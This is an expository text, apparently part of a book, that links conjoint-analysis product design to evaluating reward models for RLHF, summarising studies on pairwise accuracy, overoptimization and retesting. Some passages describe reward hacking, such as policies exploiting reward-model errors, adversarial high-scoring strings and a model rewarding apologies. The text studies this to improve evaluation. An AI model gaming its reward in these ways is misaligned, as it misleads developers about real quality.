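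Wang and Curry addressed this in *A robust approach to the share-of-choice product design problem* (2012) by including the uncertainty in each person's partworths in the search. On a large commercial dataset, their designs won over significantly more people outside the sample than designs from earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than an improved worst-case result because it shows a gain among people whose answers had not shaped the design. *A Robust Share-of-Choice Model* (Moresino, 2021) extended the method to uncertainty about how much people value competitors' products.

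Protecting against the worst case can mean missing a large opportunity. Suppose watch X would earn $50 million in a weak market and $60 million in a strong one, while watch Y would earn $45 million and $100 million, respectively. X has the better worst case. But in a strong market, X would earn $40 million less than Y, while in a weak market, Y would earn only $5 million less than X. A firm that wants to minimize its largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it earns and what the better choice would have earned, would therefore choose Y.

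Wang and Gutierrez (2022), in *Robust Product Line Design by Protecting the Downside While Minding the Upside*, compared these two goals on real conjoint data and found that neither was better overall. They recommend plotting each product line's worst outcome against its largest relative regret and choosing from the lines that no other line beats on both. They add that missed opportunities are especially dangerous for a market leader, because a later entrant can design its products once everyone knows what customers want.

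### Recombining features and writing new text

A firm can use conjoint analysis to search thousands of designs, all made from features that respondents saw. Each respondent in the laptop bag survey saw at most 32 of the 3,584 bags, under 1%. Yet if a bag's utility is the sum of its features' partworths, the firm can score every bag from only a few estimates, and a bag's score can't have a large error unless some of its partworth estimates do.

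This also weakens the optimizer's curse. Suppose nobody cares about any of the nine optional features, and the estimated partworth of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search adds every feature whose estimate is positive. Each feature adds 0.04 to the overestimate on average, so the best-scoring of the 512 combinations looks 0.36 points better than it is. If the 512 designs had independent errors of the same typical size, the best-scoring one would look about 0.65 points better than it is.

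The protection depends on a product's value being the sum of its partworths. People may like a large bag and like a bag with many pockets, but find a large bag with many pockets too heavy. A model without that interaction will overrate the combination, and the search will tend to choose it because it combines the features people like. Ten features have 45 possible two-way interactions, far too many to estimate reliably from 16 questions per person. Bertsimas and Mišić assumed no interactions in any of their models, so even their robust product line has no protection against this mistake.

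Prices outside the tested range are another exception. The smartwatch survey covered $299 to $449. If utility falls by 0.5 for every $50 within that range, a simulator can extend the line to $549, but many people may refuse to spend more than $500 on a watch. Revenue searches are likely to run into this problem because they often push towards high prices. All five bags in the 3-segment line cost $100, the highest price allowed. Without that limit, the program might well have chosen higher prices, for which the survey had no data. The simplest safeguard is to limit the search to tested prices.

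A language model's possible answers have no such list of tested levels. Training can lead the policy to write text unlike anything annotators compared, and the reward model will still score it. There may be no labelled answer similar enough to show whether that score is reasonable. The risk is smaller when the options are fixed. LLMAdBench, for example, has four advertisement positions, so the search is simpler than in most conjoint studies.

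The method of optimization determines how far the search goes. Best-of-n picks from answers the starting policy already writes, so if the labelled answers came from a similar policy, most candidates will resemble them. Reinforcement learning can make once-rare answers common, and a direct search for high-scoring text can go further. Kwa and colleagues ran such a search against the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, changing strings step by step to raise the score. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama chat model's answers, but Llama had practically no chance of writing it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. With a KL penalty of ordinary strength, that gain would be too small to move training towards the string, though other reward models may give high scores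 to bad text that is much easier to reach.

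## How well does pairwise accuracy predict the result of training on a reward model?

A developer choosing between two reward models could train a policy on each and compare the policies. That takes far more compute than running a benchmark, so developers usually pick the reward model with the higher pairwise accuracy and expect it to produce the better policy. Since 2022, researchers have tested this expectation by optimizing policies against several reward models and comparing the results with the models' accuracy.

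### Early experiments

Nobody can observe the ground-truth reward, so most of these experiments simulate it. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and optimized policies against other, less reliable ones, a design that later experiments followed. A policy's score under the less reliable model could keep rising while its score under the stand-in fell.

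*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than from the most accurate ones. Separate, highly accurate reward models, one for each task, scored the policies. The paper's explanation is that moderately accurate models made training more balanced and stable. Most later experiments have found a positive, though often weak, relationship between accuracy and results.

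Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges instead. They trained language models on selected reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that got fewer votes. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less well for other people's reward models than for their own, and suggested the same cause.

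Frick and colleagues built a benchmark from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes and from questions with checkable answers. For each checkable question, a single language model wrote 32 answers, as it might during best-of-n. Results varied a great deal by subject. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct answer higher in 73% of maths pairs but only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing. On the coding questions, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. The six best-of-n failures that Gui and colleagues found were also all in code generation.

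### Ten reward models that judge one another

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the relationship more systematically. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different proportion of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings.

The researchers optimized answers to 2,733 RewardBench prompts in two ways. One was best-of-n with 1,280 answers per prompt. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They ran PPO without a KL penalty. To compare results, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each policy achieved:

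$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized on the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized directly on the ground truth with the same settings. If $\pi_0$ averages 1.0, $\pi$ averages 2.5 and $\pi^*$ averages 3.0, optimizing on the reward model achieves 75% of the gain from optimizing on the ground truth.

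The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different policies. The researchers also ranked the policies and noted the rank of the one from the most accurate reward model. The mean reciprocal of that rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where 0.50 is the score if the most accurate reward model always produces the second-best policy.

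These conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, because flipping labels at random makes reward models worse in much the same way, whereas commercial and open models differ in data, architecture and systematic biases. Even so, the PPO result was unstable. When the researchers tested the effect of a KL penalty, using the same reward models as in the main experiment, the correlation without the penalty was 0.48.

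A moderate penalty improved the prediction. The correlation was 0.50 at a penalty weight of 0.01, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. Wen and colleagues suggest that a small penalty keeps PPO closer to its starting point and makes it more stable, while a large one starts to dominate training. Training could collapse at a weight of 0.5.

### Agreement about the best answers

Accuracy on some comparisons predicts the outcome better than accuracy on others. Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by ground-truth reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most informative test sets paired middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and excellent answers with middling ones for PPO. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy's answers further up the ranking.

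For example, suppose answers come in four equally common grades: bad, fair, good and excellent. Reward model X guesses between good and excellent answers but ranks every other pair of grades correctly. Reward model Y guesses only between bad and fair answers. Each model guesses on one of the six kinds of pair, so both are 92% accurate. Once training has eliminated the bad and fair answers, X can only guess and can't improve the policy further, while Y still ranks every pair correctly.

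Testing on answers from the policy that the developer will optimize had mixed results. It lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The answers' positions in the ranking mattered more than which model wrote them.

Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The low correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, which ignores the scale of the reward scores.

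The choice of prompts also mattered. For best-of-n on maths questions, the result had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs and 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other subjects. For PPO, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with the maths result, lower than for any other subject. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one subject can affect its answers in another.

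### Why a good best-of-n result may not carry over to training

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons to validate RewardBench 2. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.) Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the most predictive, and maths scores predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

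They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on similar preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, as expected, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about 60.3.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse, usually ones with a different origin from the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap between reward models of different origin.

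Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the leading model itself. This advice rests on only 17 models, all of which had to split text into tokens the same way as the policy. That requirement excluded most other model families, so the experiment can't show how lineage matters across families.

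### When accurate scores teach slowly

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can improve more slowly when trained on a perfectly accurate reward model than on an inaccurate one.

Their argument concerns reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model puts the answers that a policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$, it is

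$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - V)^2\right], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$$

where $V$ is the average score of the policy's answers. In a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each answer, with a higher number making the answer more likely, basic reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changes that number at the rate

$$\text{push on answer } y = \pi(y)\,[r(x,y) - V]$$

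Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and does so faster if the policy already produces that answer often. When all the likely answers score close to the average, each update is small.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and answer C is gibberish, worse than both. The policy writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs ranked correctly | Push on A |
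|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.375 |

The policy initially learns to write A 150 times as fast with the second model, even though that model wrongly scores gibberish above B. Both models' scores span about 1.5 points, but almost all of the first model's range separates gibberish from sensible text, a distinction this policy already makes.

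For a weaker policy that writes B and C half the time each, the first reward model would be better to train on. It scores B well above C, while training on the second would lead the policy to write gibberish. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on the policy, and a benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect that.

The general theorem puts a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement. With other factors held fixed, this limit is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and in some of them, training on a reward model with high variance worked better than training on the ground-truth reward.

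Slow learning is a different problem from overoptimization. With enough time, training on the perfectly accurate model in the example would still lead the policy to write A, but a developer with a fixed computing budget may stop long before then. GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences between scores in a group, but not if all the scores are identical.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

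Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the push formula and its extensions to work out which errors matter for reinforcement learning.

A scoring error usually does little harm if the answer still scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 2.0 and a poor answer deserves 0.5 but gets 1.2. Both scores are below the average, so training makes the answer rarer either way. The exception is an excellent answer that scores below the average, because training then makes that answer rarer too.

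Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also matter little, because training pushes each answer in proportion to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length of training, such errors barely change the final policy if the answers start out rare enough. This helps explain why training may never reach the high-scoring policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which depend on making a very rare answer slightly less rare.

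More surprisingly, a reward model can help by scoring a mediocre answer too low. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and 79 different bad ones 1% of the time each. The correct rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one.

| | Probability | Push under the true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
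|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 1% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre answer | 20% | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre answer gets a push about 18 times as strong as the best one, mainly because the policy produces it much more often. Probabilities must add up to one, so the best answer's probability falls at first even though its push is positive. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. With the wrong score, only the best answer gets a positive push, and its probability rises from the start. The reward model is now less accurate, because it no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the 79 bad ones, but it trains the policy better.

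Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Their proof treats the answers as unrelated, but in a real language model, learning a mediocre answer may also make similar, better answers more likely. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward could then remove a useful step toward them.

They found the effect in practice with prompts that imposed two rules on the answer, such as starting with a verb. When a small language model got half a point for each rule it followed, it sometimes learned only the rule it already followed more often. Rewarding it only when it followed both rules could teach it both. If the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work.

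By the same reasoning, a scoring error can be harmful without causing outright reward exploitation. A bad answer with a middling score can't beat the best answer in the long run, but it can delay learning in the same way if the policy already writes it often.

### A measure that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turned part of this analysis into harm-aware accuracy. Write $\bar{V}(x_i)$ for the average score that the reward model gives to a sample of the policy's own answers to prompt $x_i$. With one preferred answer and $K$ rejected ones per prompt,

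$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{k} r(x_i, y_{ik}^-) < \max\{r(x_i, y_i^+),\, \bar{V}(x_i)\}\right]$$

The reward model passes if each rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average. In this invented test, each prompt has one rejected answer and a policy average of 2.0.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Standard accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
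|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | Wrong | Wrong |

Standard accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. Training would discourage the rejected answer to prompt 3, even though the reward model ranks that pair incorrectly, but it would encourage the rejected answer to prompt 4.

The measure can be too lenient. If the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test answers, all of those answers may score below the policy's average. The reward model would then get 100% even if it ranked them at random. The measure also does not count the error on prompt 3 when the preferred answer is the best one available, the exceptional case in which that error can do real damage.

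To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in ground-truth reward better than standard accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 for both measures, and some were negative.

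Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely produces didn't consistently improve the prediction. So errors on rare answers don't seem to be the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly here, although such errors may be harmless in theory.

### Equally accurate judges, different policies

Several other studies from 2026 compare language models that act as judges. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3 and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, while RRM-32B scored 74.7% and 88.5%. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

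Lai and colleagues argue that pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to training results because judges can reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, someone describes a humiliating presentation, and the judge prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A benchmark would count that verdict as correct, but a policy trained with this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. Lai's team had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

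Comparing two judges can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. The more successful judge also came from the same model family as the policy, which may have helped it. Lai and colleagues got better evidence by training their own judges. When they rewarded an 8B judge for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks, but its share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 fell from 45% to 35%. They report that judges trained this way produced consistently better policies.

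In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy trained with the most accurate judge performed worst. The judges decided whether answers to science questions met each item on a list of criteria. Four were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers, and the fifth wrote out its verdicts. The table shows the judges' agreement with GPT-4o's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score GPT-4o gave to policies trained with judges of each type.

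| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, so every judge helped a great deal. The rank correlation across the five rows is −0.5, but five judges and one starting policy are too few to conclude that higher agreement does harm. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes scored more answers near the limit, so GRPO had smaller differences to learn from. That fits the theory about reward variance, though they present it only as a possible explanation.

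*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The policies wrote pairs of stories, and training made the story the judge preferred in each pair more likely. A larger model trained on Reddit votes served as the ground truth. The reasoning judges agreed with this model more often at every size tested, but training with the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

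The results also depended on when training stopped. Training a 4B reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%, and a policy trained with it reached a peak rating of 803. By the end of the run, that policy's rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original judge. In a separate test of partly trained judges, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

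However, the simulated ground truth may have favoured the immediate judges, because it also answered without reasoning and all the models came from the same Qwen3 family. When the researchers had a different model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the immediate judge began with the same line. The ratings may therefore reflect the ground-truth model's preferences more than the quality of the writing.

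### Why the correlations differ so much

The main results look contradictory side by side.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | What judged the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another of the ten | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another of the ten | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests of skills | 0.87 |
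| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests of skills | Levels off among decent models |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of four policies | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |

Part of the difference could come from the range of reward models. Comparing terrible models with excellent ones gives a higher correlation than comparing several good ones, even if accuracy has the same effect in both cases. Suppose results follow a straight line with the same random scatter everywhere, and the correlation across a wide range of models is $r$. In a group whose accuracies have only a fraction $u$ of the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

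$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of $r = 0.87$ falls to 0.66 in a group of models whose accuracies are half as spread out, and to 0.40 in one where they are a quarter as spread out. This may be why Wen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship among reward models trained on different amounts of the same data, since those models had similar accuracy. It could also contribute to the negative result for the top models on the original RewardBench.

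A narrow range of scores is a less likely explanation for Shang and colleagues' result, because they chose their 13 reward models to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Chance could account for some of the result. With 13 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. But the correlations were below 0.4 for four different policies, so a true value near 0.87 is very unlikely.

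The simulated ground truth probably doesn't explain the low figures. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM both to label the test pairs and to judge the policies, so they measured accuracy and results against the same standard. They saw similar patterns with a different ground-truth model and with a GPT model as the judge. Malik and colleagues used different standards for accuracy and for results, which should have made prediction harder, but still found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and best-of-n results.

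A mismatch in prompts also can't explain the low correlations, because Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of training markedly less well. A public benchmark is therefore likely to be even less useful to a developer than these correlations suggest.

That leaves the optimizer as the most likely main cause. Best-of-n uses a reward model much as an accuracy test does, to rank answers to one prompt. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training reward models, and pairwise accuracy and best-of-4 ranked them in the same order. Reinforcement learning adds the effects of score gaps, the starting policy and interactions between prompts, and it changes the answers the reward model has to judge. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends repeating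 any comparison of reward models partway through training, because the incentives they create may have changed direction by then. Ma and colleagues report that their personalized benchmark predicts policy results better than other benchmarks do. But across their six reward models, it predicted best-of-n results no better than it predicted reinforcement learning results, which doesn't fit this explanation.

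Accuracy can also mislead when developers use scores to pick training examples from many prompts at once. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it could push all those answers into the selected set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that the reward model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a lower-rated set of answers than a model trained to predict each prompt's average score.

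However, a weak correlation does little harm when the reward models would produce similar results. Suppose four reward models would raise the ground-truth reward by 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. Even if accuracy were unrelated to their order, choosing the worst would give up only 10% of the best available gain. Malik and colleagues' PPO results were similarly close for related reward models with decent scores, so a developer could use accuracy to discard the weak ones and lose little by choosing any of the rest. The serious mistake is to choose a reward model that makes the policy collapse, as RRM-32B did despite scoring 88.5% on RewardBench 2.

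## How can a model be tested on the options it will select?

Holdout questions and benchmark pairs exist before the model is used to select anything, so they probably won't include the product or answer it ranks first. Marketers and AI developers both address this by having the model select an option and then asking people about it.

### Showing the winners to new people

Bryan Orme ran a small test of this kind, published in Sawtooth Software's 2018 conference proceedings. The "product" was a sentence about a trip. It had six parts with six possible wordings each, giving 46,656 possible sentences. The parts interact strongly, because a word like "taste" fits with pastries but not with beaches.

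Orme ran a standard survey and an adaptive one, in which later respondents saw more of the combinations that earlier respondents had liked. He analysed each survey in two ways and searched for the best sentence about each of six subjects, such as hills or wines. These four methods recommended different sentences, so 53 new people compared all 24 winners and six random sentences. The scores below add up to 100 across the 30 sentences. The averages are geometric means, so one bad sentence lowers a method's average sharply.

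| Survey | Analysis | Average score of the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | One set of partworths for everyone, many interactions | 4.44 |
| Adaptive | Counts of earlier choices | 3.68 |
| Standard | One set of partworths for everyone, many interactions | 3.85 |
| Standard | Individual partworths, two interactions | 3.45 |
| None | Random sentences | 0.24 |

When both surveys used the same kind of model, the adaptive one found better sentences than the standard one, and the difference was statistically significant. But the adaptive survey also let people pick several sentences per question, so it collected more data from each person.

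Beating the random sentences proves little, because they included a nonsensical one about tourists smelling the beaches of Colorado. A firm would learn more by comparing its winner with the product it already sells. The retest can't measure regret, because nobody knows whether the other sentences include a better one.

### Experiments that search as they learn

A firm that tests only its final design has to start over if the result is bad. *Optimal Product Design by Sequential Experiments in High Dimensions* (Joo, Thompson and Allenby, 2019) instead uses the results of each round of a study to choose the designs for the next. The paper applies this method to the packaging of a consumer product, with a choice of 12 pictures, 11 claims, 6 materials and 12 sub-brand names, which make 9,504 possible packages.

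The study had five rounds, each with about 450 people. Each person answered 23 questions, picking a favourite from three new designs and a standard package that appeared every time. Each round covered up to 345 designs. The researchers then refitted their model, estimated the probability that each candidate design would beat the best one so far, and put the most promising designs into the next round.

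Under this rule, a design with a lower predicted utility can be tested first if its prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the best package so far has a utility of 1.2. Package A has a predicted utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and package B has a predicted utility of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors are normal, A has a 16% chance of beating the current best and B has a 31% chance, so B gets tested first.

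A conventional survey is designed to estimate every partworth precisely, including those of features that won't appear on the final package. In a simulation, Joo and colleagues compared their sequential method with an adaptive survey with the same broad aim. Among the 100 best designs, predicted and true utilities had a correlation of 0.64 with their method and 0.26 with the other. Among the 500 best, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.70. Their method's advantage was therefore limited to the very best designs, which are the ones a firm might launch.

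The manufacturer also ran three rival studies of the same package, including a one-shot choice-based conjoint survey. A new group of 523 people then chose among the four winning packages or declined them all, and they favoured the package from the sequential experiment. Some of that gain may have come from the model rather than the sequence of rounds, because the one-shot study's model had no interactions. Each method also supplied only one package, so the vote compares the four packages precisely but is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another product.

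### Choosing questions to suit the decision

Conjoint analysts usually estimate partworths and then search for the best design as if the estimates were correct. *An End-to-end Model for Share-of-choice Product Line Design Problem* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes directly from survey answers to a design. Each answer rules out some partworths, but a short survey still leaves a range of possible values for each person. The usual search uses a single value from that range, such as its centre. Liu's team counts someone as a buyer only if at least one product in the line would be acceptable to them whichever of the remaining values is true.

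For example, a person's answers might imply that watch A is worth between −0.4 and 1.8 points more to them than buying nothing, and watch B between 0.2 and 1.0. The midpoints are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so the usual search would select A, even though only B is certain to be acceptable to this person.

The number of respondents who are certain to buy gives a guaranteed minimum market share among the respondents, where "market share" means the percentage who would find at least one product in the line acceptable. This is a form of robust optimization applied to the survey answers. The guarantee holds only if people answer according to their true preferences and a product's utility is the sum of its partworths.

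The method also chooses survey questions to help find a better design. Each question asks people to compare the best design so far with an exploratory one that might do better if the unknown partworths are favourable. Liu and colleagues prove that this process ends after a finite number of rounds. In their simulations, it reached a good market share with fewer questions than a fixed survey or an adaptive survey designed to estimate the partworths.

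### New labels for a changing policy

Reinforcement learning changes the answers that a reward model has to score, and more labels on the old answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the old answers is the best approximation for those answers. If the model can't be right everywhere, the best approximation for the new answers will be different, and fitting the model to unlimited data on the old answers won't produce it.

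Suppose an answer's true value rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and falls at the same rate after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. Labels on answers of 100 to 200 words produce a line that slopes upwards, so the policy learns to write longer and longer answers. A million more labels on short answers would not change the slope, but labels on the policy's new answers of 500 to 600 words would reverse it. A neural network can fit a curve, but it can't learn from short answers alone where the curve turns.

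Developers can deal with this by sampling answers from the current policy, having people compare them, and retraining the reward model before continuing. Before retraining, they can use the new labels to test the old reward model. Once those labels are in the training data, developers need other labels to test the new model.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model gave better results when trained on the policy's own outputs than when trained on answers from elsewhere. It also gave better results than ready-made language models used as judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so the experiment shows the benefit of using the policy's own answers rather than of new human labels.

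A less resource-intensive approach is to give the reward model information about how the policy is changing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this with the policy's internal activations. In its case study, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's activations differed clearly between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. A developer could use such differences to flag unusual answers, but someone would still have to judge whether those answers were bad.

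### A retest with 200 prompts

Suppose a developer plans to use best-of-16. The developer draws 16 answers from the current policy for each of 200 held-out prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the developer pairs the top-scoring answer to each prompt with one chosen at random from the other 15. People then compare the two answers, shown in random order, without knowing which one scored highest. The test requires 3,200 generated answers but only 200 human judgments.

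In this invented case, people prefer the reward model's pick on 132 prompts, a win rate of 66%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.66 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{200}} = 0.66 \pm 0.066$$

or about 59% to 73%. The whole interval is above 50%, so people prefer the selected answers to random ones. Barring ties, the reward model always scores its own pick above the other answer. The win rate is therefore also its pairwise accuracy on these pairs.

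The developer can also calculate the reward model's predicted win rate by averaging its Bradley-Terry probabilities over all the prompts. If this is 84%, the prediction is 18 points too high, far more than chance would explain.

Splitting the prompts by the size of the score gap shows where the overstatement comes from.

| Prompts | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | 95% confidence interval |
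|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the smaller gaps | 74% | 78% | 70–86% |
| 100 with the larger gaps | 94% | 54% | 44–64% |

The predictions are about right when the gap is small. When it is large, the top-scoring answer does little or no better than a random one. Shrinking all the scores wouldn't solve this, because the picks with larger leads win less often. The developer should read those 100 picks, which may share a fault such as needless apologies, and expand the training data with new comparisons of similar answers. The developer should also choose the split before looking at the labels, because searching through many splits will usually turn up some pattern by chance.

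Telling two good reward models apart takes more labels. Suppose both models pick the same answer on 80 of the 200 prompts. People then only need to compare their picks on the other 120. If the second model's pick wins 70 of those, its win rate is 58%, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many labels.

### Training a policy as a trial

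A developer can test how candidate reward models will work in reinforcement learning by briefly training a policy on each one and comparing the results. A retest of best-of-16 doesn't show this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends judging the trained policy by independent tests rather than by the reward model that trained it, and tracking answers that get unusually high rewards but do badly on an independent check.

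Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran such trials with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 maths problems. Each run lasted 100 steps with the same settings, and only the reward differed. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One judge had extra training in making decisions, and the other used a language model's ordinary next-word probabilities. Neither judge was given the correct answers.

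Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained one policy on random rewards, to show how much training would help without a useful reward, and another on the correct answers, to show how much a perfect reward could achieve. They then checked every policy's answers to 500 new problems against the answer key.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
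| Judge using ordinary word probabilities | 75.5% |
| Judge trained to make decisions | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The better judge achieved nearly all of the gain available from the correct answers, and the random reward achieved almost none. But the 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance. Its confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 3.1, and testing one policy twice gave accuracies of 74.9% and 73.9%. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because each reward had only one.

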